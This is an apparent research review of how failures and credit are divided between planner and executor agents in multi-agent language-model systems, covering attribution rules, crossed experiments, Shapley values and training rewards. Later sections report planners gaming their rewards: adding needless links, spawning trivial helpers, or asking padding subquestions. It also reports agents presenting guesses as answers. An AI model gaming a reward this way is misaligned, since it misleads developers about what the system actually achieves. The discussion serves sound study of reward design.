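Researchers don't always follow their own rule of blaming the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. The Who&When annotators often found mistakes by several agents and had to select the most serious, which Zhang and colleagues admit can be subjective. The most serious mistake may not be the one the rule would pick. CHIEF uses the rule in its formal definition, but it prompts the model to prefer the step that first makes recovery hard or impossible, "rather than the earliest deviation".

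The labels are also mostly predictions about runs that never happened, because labeling a step under either rule requires predicting how the agents would have continued. The Who&When experts used their judgment to make these predictions, and EMFA uses a model. TraceElephant includes systems that researchers can run again, so they can sometimes test the prediction. When its developers had an attribution method re-run the system from suspicious steps, the method's step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. Even a re-run is only one sample, because the same agent can respond differently to the same correction.

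Planners usually act early, so they tend to be blamed under the earliest-correction rule, and they tend not to be blamed under the point-of-no-return rule if a later agent could have repaired the damage. TraceElephant attributed 18% to 29% of failures to planners and orchestrators, depending on the system. That share would probably be higher for the same runs under the earliest-correction rule.

Automatic judges may also miss planning errors because these errors take time to show. On the Magentic-One runs in TraceElephant, judges found the responsible step in 8% of cases when it was in the first third of the run and 52% when it was in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad split or assignment may look harmless until a later step fails, whereas late errors often leave visible contradictions.

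### When wrong answers count as bad decomposition

The categories in an error analysis can also shift blame to the planner. In *D²PLAN*, Luo, Wu and Feng (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They had Gemini 3 Pro read each failed run from the beginning, stop at the first error, and assign it to one of four categories. One is for faulty decomposition, two are for searches that return only irrelevant documents, depending on whether the agent tries to fix the problem, and the fourth is for everything else. The model's labels agreed fairly well with human labels on 100 runs (kappa 0.72).

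For earlier search agents, Luo and colleagues attribute 29% of failures to a poor series of searches and 63% to misleading or irrelevant search results. The 29% is only a rough estimate of how often decomposition causes failure, because the judge stops at the first error. A poor subquestion counts even if the agent recovers from it and later fails for another reason, but not if the agent had already misread a document before writing it.

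The decomposition category also includes some answering errors. If an agent receives a factual subquestion, doesn't search, and gives a wrong answer from memory, the judge is instructed to call this faulty decomposition, even if the subquestion was good.

One test question asks for the distance from Nashville to the place where the baseball player Hod Lisenbee died. A sound decomposition would ask where Lisenbee died, then how far that place is from Nashville. The agent Search-R1 correctly found that he died in Clarksville, Tennessee. When its search for the distance returned no figure, it answered 60 miles. The correct answer is 45. Luo and colleagues classify this as a failure to deal with irrelevant search results. If the agent had given the same wrong distance without searching, they would have classified the error as faulty decomposition, even though the subquestion would have been the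 same.

Luo and colleagues' own system did no better on this question. It searched again with different wording, still found no distance, and answered 95 miles. They traced the problem to the search collection, whose copy of the Clarksville article was missing the distance. Neither a better plan nor a better search could have retrieved it. The agents were still wrong to present a guess as an answer, but a method that must blame every failure on an agent cannot record that the documents were incomplete.

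Grouping the errors this way is practical in D²Plan because the same agent writes the subquestions and decides whether to search, so both mistakes are reasons to train that agent differently. But if different agents do these jobs, the category mixes the planner's errors with the executor's, and a developer could rewrite good subquestions because the executor answered from memory instead of searching.

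### Planner and executor in a loop

Blame is especially hard to divide when a planner and an executor keep repeating the same failed exchange. Wang and colleagues include a rule for these loops in CHIEF. Under this rule, the planner is responsible if it keeps giving essentially the same instruction despite repeated signs of failure, while the executor is responsible if it keeps producing bad results even though the planner tries sensible changes.

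In one example of a planner's failure, the planner asks for information about version 2 of something. The web agent finds that version 1 is out of date and returns a link to version 2. The planner should then send the web agent to that link, but instead keeps telling it to explore version 1, and the system eventually gives a wrong answer based on version 1. Blaming the planner is reasonable because the web agent had already supplied the information needed to break the loop.

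Wang and colleagues give an example of a failure they blame on the executor. The planner asks for a place in a particular area that is open 24 hours and offers self-service printing. The web agent ignores the self-service requirement and returns an unsuitable place. The planner notices the omission and repeats the requirements, but the web agent makes a similar mistake.

The second verdict seems fair, but the rule may not support it. The planner responded to the failure mainly by repeating its requirements, and the rule counts repetition against the planner unless pointing out the missed requirement is enough of a change. Wang and colleagues treat the planner's response as a reasonable change of strategy, but another judge could see it as the same instruction with more emphasis.

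Whether the planner is to blame also depends on how much it should adapt to its executor. If a decomposition's quality depends only on the task, the planner did its part by stating the requirements clearly. If quality also depends on the executor, a planner that has seen an executor miss the same requirement twice should try something else. It could first ask for all printing shops in the area and then ask about self-service at each one, or it could give the task to another agent.

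EMFA handles loops slightly differently. It finds the earliest step that starts or sustains the loop and checks whether the instruction was ambiguous or wrong, or whether the executor failed to follow a valid one. Under CHIEF's rule, a planner that kept changing a vague subquestion without making it clearer could escape blame if the changes looked sensible. This is less likely under EMFA's rule, which puts more weight on the quality of the original instruction.

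Analysing loops helps EMFA reproduce the annotators' labels, at least on some systems. Removing this analysis lowered its step accuracy from 50.0% to 33.3% on the generated teams, but only from 32.8% to 31.0% on the hand-built system. CHIEF's loop rule was removed only together with three other checks, so the results don't isolate its effect.

### One culprit or several?

Most of these methods must attribute a failure to one agent and one step. In the ambiguous Guggenheim example, this hides that either of two corrections would have saved the run. The planner could have named Bilbao, or the executor could have checked the original question. A developer can choose between these fixes without deciding which agent was at fault. They might fix the planner because clearer subquestions would help every executor, or fix the executor because checking the original question would also protect it from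 other vague subquestions.

In other runs, no single correction is enough. Suppose the planner asks the same ambiguous question, but one executor also misreports Gehry's birth year as 1949 before another returns 1959 for the museum. The composer calculates that Gehry was 10 and answers Utzon. Correcting only the planner's mistake makes Gehry 48, and correcting only the birth year makes him 30. Both ages are below Utzon's 55, so the answer is still wrong.

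Responsibility for the failure now depends on small details of the definition. Under the literal Who&When wording, correcting the planner's mistake also makes every later step correct, so the run succeeds and the planner is responsible. In EMFA's version, the other executor's mistake stays in place, so no single mistake is responsible, because correcting any one of them leaves the answer wrong. Under the point-of-no-return rule, the executor that reported 1949 is responsible, because after that only a second, lucky error could have produced the right answer. The ambiguous subquestion then gets no blame, although it could have made the run fail by itself.

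Failures can also build up from many small deviations, none of them fatal alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CHIEF looks for one decisive cause and that they have not shown it works for gradual failures. For example, if a market analysis failed because of a slightly narrow plan, two incomplete searches and an overconfident summary, reporting only the worst of the four would give the developer a poor account of what happened.

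Jiang and colleagues define the problem more broadly, as identifying a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure. This definition can represent shared responsibility, but the root-fault test behind their 81.0% and 63.3% still uses one responsible agent and one key step. A model can therefore score well on that test without identifying everything that went wrong.

A fuller record would list every mistake and whether correcting it alone would have saved the run. For the ambiguous question, correcting either the planner's or the executor's mistake would have been enough. With the wrong year of birth added, no single correction would have been enough, so the developer would know to try combinations. This soon takes many reruns, because five mistakes have 31 possible combinations to correct. Blaming a single agent is a reasonable shortcut when someone needs a place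 to start debugging, as long as they don't conclude that the other agents did well.

Single-culprit labels are also more useful across many runs than for individual ones. On the hand-built system in Who&When, all three of the 2025 procedures correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent culprit, despite many mistakes on single runs. With enough runs, mistakes spread evenly across agents matter less. But assigning every ambiguous failure to the planner will overstate the planner's share of failures no matter how many runs a developer examines.

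## Can experiments separate the planner's contribution from the executor's?

Attributing a failure mostly depends on predicting how the run would have gone if one step had been different. Researchers can test these predictions by replacing the planner or the executor and running the system again. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead labelled failed runs of GPT-5 and Claude agents, and found planning errors among the dominant causes on long tasks. Their labels don't show how many of those runs a better planner would have saved, because a run with a corrected plan can still fail at a later step.

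### Swaps, oracles and crossed designs

The simplest experiment is to change the planner while keeping the executor and composer fixed, or change the executor while keeping the planner fixed, and compare success rates. Changing the planner measures the difference between the two planners only when they work with that executor. If the executor fails on almost any subquestion, even a much better planner will make little difference.

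An oracle test replaces one component with a stand-in that supplies correct output. If the oracle replaces the planner, the executor starts from correct subquestions, so the remaining failures come mostly from execution or composition. If the oracle replaces the executor, the planner's own subquestions get correct answers, so the remaining failures come from the plan or the composer. This oracle has to answer each subquestion as written. If it guesses what the planner meant, it can hide a planning mistake, as Ought's human oracles could have done.

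Testing a system with an oracle plan measures how much it could still gain from better planning, not how much its planner already contributes. If a system succeeds on 60% of tasks with its own planner and 65% with an oracle plan, better planning seems to offer only 5 more points, even though a poor planner might have lowered the success rate to 20%. A correct plan also isn't always the best one for a given executor. In experiments by Zenkner and colleagues, the system solved some tasks with a trained planner that it failed with the reference subgoals.

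A crossed design tests every planner with every executor, which takes four sets of runs if there are two of each. It shows whether how much a better planner helps depends on the executor, which swapping the planner and the executor separately does not show.

### Scaling one role at a time

Cai and colleagues swapped models in their three-role search system in two series of experiments. The composer, which receives only the question, the sub-queries and the executors' reports, was always Qwen3-32B. The planner does not help combine the results, unlike the orchestrator in SwarmBench.

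DeepSeek was not used as the composer because it answered too many of the test questions correctly without any search (36.65%, compared with 18.58% for Qwen3-32B). DeepSeek's recall could have hidden failures in planning or search.

The test set had 3,869 questions from five benchmarks (2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA, MuSiQue, PopQA and Bamboogle), after Cai and colleagues removed 256 questions that the planner had answered without searching. The table shows exact match, the percentage of final answers identical to the reference, averaged over four runs per question.

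| Model | As planner, with Qwen3-1.7B as executor | As executor, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.86 | 39.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.04 | 40.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.59 | 41.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.26 | 40.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.94 | 40.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.18 | 41.77 |

Scaling the planner added 11.32 points, compared with 2.59 for scaling the executor. Cai and colleagues conclude that decomposition is the bottleneck and that developers should use a strong planner with a small executor. They also trained the smallest executor on selected search records, some from the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it reached 41.81, the same level as the largest executor. Before training, it had searched twice for the same sub-query only 11 times in 6,348, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so about 40% of the time.

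A plan can fail even when every retrieval is accurate. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to identify the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as planner, the first sub-query was for Hugh's father and the second was for the father's mother, which led to the correct answer, Margaret Montgomerie. With Qwen3-1.7B as planner, the first sub-query was for Hugh's mother instead. The executor correctly returned Anne Livingstone, the next sub-query was for her parents, and the final answer was Helenor Hay. The executor was the same in both runs and received only the sub-queries, so it could not detect that the planner had followed the wrong side of the family.

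### Is decomposition the bottleneck?

Cai and colleagues varied the planner with the weakest executor, and the executor with the strongest planner. They chose not to test every combination, so they did not pair the smallest planner with the strongest executor. If that pair scored 30.45, switching from the weakest to the strongest executor would add 2.59 points with either planner. If it scored 35, that switch would add about 7 points with the smallest planner, and switching from the smallest to the strongest planner would add about 7 points with the strongest executor instead of 11.

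Another of their experiments used the same model as both planner and executor, which partly fills the gap. Together with the two series, it gives results for all four pairings of two planners with two executors.

| | Executor Qwen3-1.7B | Executor Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Planner Qwen3-14B | 32.26 | 36.55 |
| Planner DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.18 | 40.68 |

The larger executor adds 4.29 points with the 14B planner but only 1.50 with the DeepSeek planner. The pattern is similar when Qwen3-32B replaces the 14B model in both roles (2.92 points with the Qwen3-32B planner and 1.27 with DeepSeek), though Qwen3-4B does not fit it. A better executor therefore probably helps a team with a mid-sized planner more than the executor series indicates. The better planner still adds more in this table, 6.92 points with the smaller executor and 4.13 with the larger one.

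The last step in the planner series, from Qwen3-32B to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accounts for 5.24 of the 11.32 points, but it also changes more than model size. DeepSeek-V4-Flash comes from a different model family and can already answer many of the questions. It can't pass an answer directly to the composer, and its instructions forbid guesses in sub-queries, but its prior knowledge can still affect which sub-queries it writes.

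A better planner may also help in ways that have little to do with decomposition. The planner reads the executors' reports and decides whether to ask again and when to stop. Each PopQA question needs only a single fact, so there is little to decompose. Yet the share of PopQA answers that a model judge accepted rose from 39.85% with the smallest planner to 46.70% with DeepSeek. Some of that gain probably came from better-worded requests or better responses to unhelpful reports.

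The executors also had easy tasks. The planner was instructed to write sub-queries about one fact and usually one entity, and each executor had at most three turns to search and report, which leaves a stronger model little room to do better. The experiment supports the advice to spend more on the planner in this kind of search, but it doesn't show that decomposition would be the bottleneck if each executor had to write a program or analyse a long contract.

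### When the executor changes what the planner sees

In *WorldGuide* (Deria, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), oracle plans helped only modestly in a system that makes instructional videos from an image and a goal, such as cooking fried rice. The planner, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, takes the most recent clips and outputs the next action. The executor, based on HunyuanVideo-1.5, generates a short clip of that action. These steps repeat until the planner marks the task complete. A Gemini model then judges whether the video achieves the goal.

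Deria and colleagues tested a system that succeeded on 33.33% of the tasks in their main benchmark. When they replaced the planner's choices with correct reference actions, success rose 5.49 points to 38.82%. More than 60% of tasks still failed, so execution seems to be the larger obstacle here. However, the reference actions may not be the best plan. If they come in a fixed order, they can't repeat a step that the executor failed to show, whereas the system's own planner can.

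Replacing the trained planner with its base model could have made planning look far more important in the same system. Given correctly executed steps, the trained planner chose actions with 79.66% accuracy, compared with 1.04% for the base model, so the swap would presumably have spoiled most of the videos.

Changing the executor also affected the planning. Deria and colleagues kept both trained models the same and tested the system with and without an executor memory, a compressed record of earlier clips that the planner doesn't see. The memory raised task success by 5.77 points on the main benchmark and 17.91 on a second one, and the videos completed more of the required steps. Some of this improvement is better execution, but the planner also uses each clip to make its next decision, so a clearer clip can lead to a better plan.

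The test on correctly executed steps works like an oracle executor. The trained planner's accuracy fell from 79.66% in that test to 64.03% when it relied on clips from its own executor, which suggests that poor clips lead to worse decisions. But the share of plans that GPT-5.2 rated as reaching the goal, if carried out correctly, rose from 47% when the planner was given correct steps to 92% when it was given generated clips. The two settings may therefore not be directly comparable.

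When the planner sees the executor's results before planning the next step, a stronger executor can also improve the plan, so swapping executors measures both effects together. The search system by Cai and colleagues works this way, because its planner reads each report before writing the next sub-query. Some of the 2.59 points gained with a stronger executor may therefore come from better sub-queries in later rounds.

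### Dividing a joint improvement

A crossed design shows the effect of each upgrade with each partner. In this invented example, the figures are success rates.

| | Weak executor | Strong executor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 30% | 36% |
| Strong planner | 50% | 70% |

The strong planner adds 20 points with the weak executor and 34 with the strong one. The strong executor adds 6 points with the weak planner and 20 with the strong one. This dependence on the partner is called an *interaction*, and here it is 14 points (34 minus 20). Someone who tested the planner with the strong executor, and the executor with the weak planner, would report 34 points for the planner and 6 for the executor. Testing each upgrade with the other component weak would give 20 for the planner and 6 for the executor.

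The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, averages each component's gain over both upgrade orders. Upgrading the planner first adds 20 points, and the executor then adds 20 more. Upgrading the executor first adds 6 points, and the planner then adds 34. The planner's average is 27 and the executor's is 13, which add up to the full 40-point improvement.

For *n* components, the Shapley value of component *i* is

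φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *S* is a set of components that the developer has already upgraded, *v*(*S*) is the success rate with those upgrades, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of all possible upgrade orders in which exactly the components in *S* come before *i*. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to agents with four modules (planning, reasoning, action and reflection). They started with Llama3-8B in every module and tested all 16 combinations of keeping it or replacing it with a stronger model.

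The average can hide differences that matter to someone choosing an upgrade. All three invented systems below have Shapley values of 27 for the planner and 13 for the executor.

| How the upgrades combine | Both weak | Strong planner only | Strong executor only | Both strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They reinforce each other | 30% | 50% | 36% | 70% |
| They are independent | 30% | 57% | 43% | 70% |
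| They overlap | 30% | 64% | 50% | 70% |

A developer who can afford only a new planner would reach 50%, 57% or 64%, depending on the system. If the upgrades overlap, either one alone provides most of the improvement. If they reinforce each other, it may be worth waiting until the developer can afford both. The partly crossed results from Cai and colleagues resemble the overlapping case, since a better executor helped less when the planner was already strong.

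The values also depend on the starting point. Replacing the weak planner with a worse one would increase the planner's share even if the stronger models stayed the same.

### Studies that cross both roles

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested planners and executors from several model families on 84 office, banking and travel tasks, with five runs for each planner-executor combination. For each pair of models in this table, it tested all four combinations. The first four columns of figures give the average percentage of tasks completed, and the Shapley values are calculated from these averages.

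| Weaker and stronger model | Both weaker | Stronger planner only | Stronger executor only | Both stronger | Planner's value | Executor's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash | 29.6 | 40.8 | 33.8 | 64.4 | 20.9 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini | 57.7 | 71.8 | 48.7 | 70.2 | 17.8 | −5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 76.2 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 79.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 |

In the Gemini family, the upgrades strongly reinforce each other, with the better planner adding 11 points with the weaker executor and 31 with the stronger one. With the GPT-5 models, the stronger executor lowered the score by 9 points when the planner was weak and by less than 2 when it was strong. The DeepSeek differences are small enough to be noise. Dong and colleagues conclude that the planner matters more than the executor, which fits the Gemini and GPT-5 results but not the DeepSeek ones.

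*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng et al., 2026) tested all 16 planner-executor pairings of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1 in five domains. It compared each mixed team with a baseline that costs about the same and splits the tasks between two single-model teams, one for each model in the pair. On SWEBench-Lite, where agents fix software bugs, GPT-5.4 as planner with MiniMax-M2.7 as executor scored 44 points above the baseline. With the roles swapped, the team scored 8.1 points below it. On FinanceBench, where all four models perform about equally well, mixing them made almost no difference.

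They also calculated Shapley values for replacing a weak model with a strong one in each role. The planner was the bottleneck in some domains and the executor in others, so Cai and colleagues' result isn't a general rule. Cost matters as well as the size of the gain, and the executor typically cost six times as much per task as the planner, mostly because it had to read so much tool output.

*OptAgent* (2026) found a more consistent pattern in one domain, building operations. It tested every combination of five orchestrator sizes and five specialist agent sizes. Accuracy depended mainly on the orchestrator, and larger specialists helped little if the orchestrator was weak.

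Other crossed studies compare having a planner with having none. In *ADaPT* (2023), adding GPT-3.5 as a planner raised the success rate on household tasks in a text-based simulation from 20.4% to 43.3% with a LLaMA-2-70B executor, and from 38.4% to 58.3% with a GPT-3.5 executor. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter model with every combination of five components, including planning. On average, planning lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on HotpotQA and 5.7 on GSM8K. This doesn't rule out a benefit from a better planner, because a small model's plans may be worse than no plan.

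### Better models with worse plans

A more capable model can be a worse planner. *Memento* (2025) kept o3 as the executor and tested two planners on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. The system scored 70.91% with GPT-4.1 as the planner and 63.03% with o3, which reasons at length before it answers. In the logs, the o3 planner often answered the question itself or wrote long plans that misled the executor.

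In *DCAS* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 similarly did better than the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 when each planned for a 30-billion-parameter executor (57.8% against 54.2% to 56.0%). One proposed explanation is that Opus's plans assume more reasoning than a small executor can do. Another is that the surrounding software suits Sonnet's style better.

Swapping planners with only one executor can't test the first explanation, because Opus might also write worse plans for a strong executor. Dong and colleagues compared two planners with each of two executors, using older models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as executor, Claude Opus 4.1 was a worse planner than Sonnet 4 (80.6% against 84.9%). With the older Sonnet 3.7 as executor, the two planners were about equal (80.0% against 79.3%). This is the opposite of what the explanation predicts, although it may not hold for the newer models.

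A better plan can also fail to help because the executor doesn't follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that general-purpose executors don't reliably preserve a plan's structure, especially when the plan has several levels. If the executor flattens two different plans into the same sequence of actions, swapping one for the other will have no effect, even if their decomposition scores differ widely.

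*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how much of the plan is reflected in the executor's work. Only the planner and a final verifier can read a task's full requirements, so the executor depends on the planner for details. On average, the planner's messages contained 79% of the critical terms from the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and their results. The 24% figure underestimates how much of the plan the executor used, because an executor can follow a requirement without repeating its wording.

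Kim and colleagues also tested all 27 combinations of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini across the three roles. They found no clear difference between the planners, but teams with Haiku as the executor scored about 3 points higher than the others. With only 25 tasks, the ranking of the teams changed almost completely from one set of runs to the next. In a separate test on 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, adding the planner raised the average score by 2.4 points. The benefit came mostly on hard tasks whose requirements contained rules that the executor could not infer.

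## How should training divide credit between planner and executor?

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, and training makes the choices behind its better attempts more likely. The simplest way to train a planner and several executors together is to give every agent the same score, based on the final answer. This reinforces bad plans when the answer happens to be right and discourages good plans when an executor carries them out badly. Researchers have tried giving planners and executors different rewards, or running the same plan several times. These changes added between 2 and 14 points in their experiments, but each method still lets the planner earn reward in some way without planning well.

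### What a shared reward teaches

Most current methods calculate each run's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the average reward of comparable runs, and reinforce choices with a positive advantage. In the invented example from the first section, 64 of 100 runs succeed, so a success has an advantage of +0.36 and a failure −0.64, whether or not the plan was sound. Sound plans still have a higher average advantage than unsound ones (+0.06 against −0.24), but a single run in which a sound plan fails has an advantage about ten times as large in magnitude as the sound plans' average.

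Executors have the same problem. If the planner doesn't request the opening dates of the two architects' buildings, the executors can return both birth dates correctly and still get −0.64. If it requests the construction start dates instead, the run happens to succeed and every agent gets +0.36.

Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, argues that the problem grows with the length of a run, because one number has to guide more decisions. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, has reported runs of its Kimi K2.5 system with up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps.

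### Paying workers for obedience

Dayan and Hinton proposed a different rule in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993). They arranged learners in a hierarchy in which each manager sets tasks for the level below. A worker is rewarded only for doing what its manager asked, whether or not that serves the manager's goal. In a simulated maze, this hierarchy explored more efficiently than an ordinary learner.

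Under the feudal rule, an executor asked when construction of the Sydney Opera House began gets full reward for answering 1959. If it correctly guesses that the planner needed the opening year and answers 1973, it gets no reward, even though that answer is more helpful in that run. This teaches executors not to cover up the planner's mistakes, so the final result becomes better evidence about the plan.

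The rule requires a way to check whether the worker did what the manager asked. In a maze, software can compare the worker's position with the target. For a subquestion in English, somebody has to know the right answer or judge the reply.

Another difficulty is that the value of a subgoal changes as the executor learns. Suppose a planner tells a simulated robot to move five metres north. The executor has barely learned to walk, so it ends up two metres east and gets stuck, and the planner records the request as a failure. Once the executor can walk, that record is misleading because the same request would now produce a different movement.

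HIRO, which Nachum, Gu and colleagues introduced in 2018, rewrites such records. It sets the subgoal in each record to whichever of ten candidates would make the *current* executor most likely to repeat the recorded movements. The candidates are the original subgoal, the movement that happened and eight random variations on that movement. In the example, the record would probably change to show that asking for two metres east led to failure, which is still true.

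This works because any movement the robot makes could also have been a subgoal. It is much harder to find an English subquestion that would make a language model repeat a given series of searches. Recent language-model methods mostly avoid the problem by keeping the executor fixed while the planner learns, leaving the executor out of the planner's reward, or training only on recent runs.

### Rewarding the planner for good answers

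In *LM²*, Juneja, Dutta and Chakraborty (2024) gave the planner a separate reward for every subquestion. After each answer, a verifier reported the type and location of any mistake. The planner and verifier were both LLaMA-2 models with 13 billion parameters, and the executor was GPT-3.5, which they did not train. All three are far weaker than the models of late 2026.

| Verifier's report on the answer | Planner's reward |
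|---|---|
| No mistake | +1.00 |
| Misunderstood the question | −0.20 |
| Conceptual or procedural mistake | −0.15 |
| Mistake in calculation | −0.05 |
| Mistake in the first step | −0.20 |
| Mistake in the first half | −0.12 |
| Mistake in the second half or the last step | −0.08 |

Several reports can apply to one answer, and their values add up. The reward for subquestion number *k* is

*R* = γ*ᵏ* × (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₉),

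where each *r* is the value for one type of report, or zero if it does not apply. The factor γ is below 1, so later subquestions count for less.

The penalties roughly divide blame by type of mistake. The planner receives a small penalty for a calculation error, because the error is mostly the executor's fault and a calculator could prevent it. The penalty for a misunderstanding is four times as large, because a misunderstanding suggests that the subquestion was incoherent or too complex.

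Juneja and colleagues tested the system on twelve categories of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Its accuracy averaged 26.0% with this training and 16.4% without it. Training on only the type of mistake gave 23.2%, and training on only its position gave 19.9%. The reward helped, but the experiment did not include a planner trained on final answers alone, so it doesn't show that separate rewards work better than a shared one.

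The formula also has no term for the final answer, and the verifier's judgment depends only on the subquestion and its answer. A planner could therefore receive +1 for asking how tall the Opera House is, even if the height doesn't help answer the original question. It could also increase its total reward by asking many subquestions. The planner receives −0.40 when an answer misunderstands the question from its first step. If that were the only possible mistake, a subquestion with a 30% chance of a flawless answer would still have a positive expected reward.

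The planner had first learned to imitate GPT-4's decompositions, and later training penalised it for drifting too far from them, which probably limited this behaviour. When Zenkner and colleagues removed a similar imitation signal, their planner collapsed into degenerate subgoals.

### Rewarding the plan before anyone carries it out

Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026), in *DecomposeR*, leave the answers out of the planner's reward. In their system, which writes long research reports, the planner makes a graph of web searches, intermediate summaries and a final report, and can revise the graph once after seeing the search results. A second role, the answerer, then writes the summaries and the report, so it acts as both executor and composer. Both roles use the same Qwen3-8B model, each with its own small set of add-on weights.

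The planner's reward is

*R* = *V* × (0.40*C* + 0.30*S* + 0.30*G*).

*V* is 1 if the plan is a properly formed graph and 0 otherwise. *C* measures how well the plan covers a rubric, a list of what a good report should include, which a stronger model wrote in advance. It is the weighted average of each rubric item's similarity to the closest piece of text in the plan. *S* depends half on how well the search queries match the rubric and half on how much they differ from one another.

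*G*, the reward for structure, is higher when several distinct summaries feed the report, when searches feed more than one summary, and when summaries combine more than one source. It also rises with the number of searches, but with diminishing returns, since *k* searches count as 1 − 1/*k*. Going from one search to two adds 0.5 to this part of the score, while going from five to ten adds only 0.1.

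The answerer's reward is close to the feudal rule. Half of it depends on whether each summary covers the points the planner specified, and a quarter on how much of the summaries' content appears in the report. The remaining quarter is a model judge's score for the report. When Hussain and colleagues removed the reward for covering the planner's points, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 51.7 to 43.6, below the 46.4 the system had scored without reinforcement learning.

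One approach is to train the planner first, then train the answerer on the finished planner's graphs. The stated reason is that if both learn at once, each has to adapt to changes in the other. Training both together with only a reward for the final report gave scores 3.7 to 4.7 points lower. That comparison changes both the schedule and the rewards, so it does not show which made the difference.

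At least part of the gain came from better plans. When GPT-4.1 carried out the plans in place of the trained answerer, plans from the separately trained planner scored 2.3 to 3.9 points higher than plans from the jointly trained one. They did about as well as plans from GPT-5, a far more capable model that was only prompted to plan.

A planner that never sees the final report cannot benefit from a lucky one, but it can still learn to exploit the scoring formula. If every search feeds two summaries and every summary has two sources, the planner earns 0.12 of a possible 1.00, regardless of their content. During training, the number of links grew faster than the number of searches and summaries. Hussain and colleagues interpret this as the planner learning to reuse evidence, but needless links would produce the same pattern. The structure reward still seems useful overall, because the average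 score fell to 45.4 without it.

A more basic weakness of the coverage score is that similarity matching can give too much credit to incomplete content, as Hussain and colleagues acknowledge. It could also credit the wrong content, such as a subquestion about when construction began when the rubric item is about the opening.

### Rewarding every agent in the tree

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, train a single model to play every role. An agent can solve its task alone or launch copies of itself to work on subtasks, and those copies can launch more copies. An agent in the middle of this tree is an executor for the agent above it and a planner for the agents below. Its reward is

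*R* = *s* + λ × (average *s* of the agents it launched directly),

where *s* is the agent's success at its own assigned task, from 0 to 1. The second part is a bonus for delegating well. If λ is 0.4, an agent that succeeds while two of its three helpers succeed earns 1.27. If it fails although all its helpers succeeded, it earns 0.4. A helper's reward does not depend on whether the original task succeeded, as in the feudal rule.

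The most direct comparison of separate and shared rewards used a small model, Qwen3-4B, in a crafting game where agents combine ingredients into new items and software can check every subtask exactly. After 100 training steps, the system solved 89% of test tasks when each agent received a reward for its own subtask, compared with 79% when every agent received the original task's reward.

Helpers usually outnumber the top agent, so Gandhi and colleagues also give each level of the tree equal total weight. Otherwise, with 8 top agents and 72 helpers, for example, the top agents would provide only a tenth of the training signal, although they make the first and broadest split. Without this weighting, the system solved 75% of tasks with separate rewards and 61% with a shared reward.

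The delegation bonus shows how easily a planner can exploit a reward. In one version, Gandhi and colleagues based the bonus on the number of successful helpers instead of their success rate. The model learned to launch many helpers on easy but unnecessary subtasks, and after 40 training steps its success at the main task dropped sharply. Using the success rate prevented this in their experiment, but it doesn't remove the incentive entirely. A planner whose only helper fails gets no bonus, but if it adds three trivial subtasks that succeed, it gets 75% of the maximum. In two of the three main experiments, including the one with the 89% result, the team set λ to zero.

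For web research, software cannot check the subtasks, so GPT-5-mini judges them. It has to fail an agent that answers its subtask correctly but delegates in a useless way, such as by passing almost the whole task to another copy without doing any meaningful work. The judge also has to consider whether the delegated subtasks are concrete and don't overlap, so its verdict combines an outcome score with a decomposition score.

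This rule penalises the agent that delegated badly, so a helper that correctly looks up an irrelevant fact can still pass. However, the judge needs to recognise both wrong subtask answers and wasteful splits, and Gandhi and colleagues do not report how often its verdicts agree with human ones.

The trained system answered 40% of 50 test questions, compared with 24% for a model trained to work alone. These figures compare delegation with no delegation, so they don't show how much the judge's rule contributed. On questions that both systems answered, the delegating system took about 18 times as long.

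### Running each decomposition several times

*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* returns to rewarding the final answer but tests each decomposition more than once. The planner, also a Qwen3-8B model, first writes the subtasks and their dependencies without any information about the executors. It then decides how many executors should work on each subtask and how they should cooperate, for example by debating or by reviewing one answer. Separate software chooses the executors.

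For each training question, the planner writes 8 decompositions and then 8 arrangements for each one, making 64 complete runs. The score of decomposition *j* is

*A*ⱼ = *M*ⱼ − *M*,

where *M*ⱼ is its average result and *M* is the average across all the decompositions. Training compares each arrangement only with others for the same decomposition.

This invented example has two decompositions with three arrangements each. A result of 1 is a success and 0 is a failure.

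| | Results | Average | Score of the decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition A | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | +1/6 |
| Decomposition B | 0, 1, 0 | 1/3 | −1/6 |

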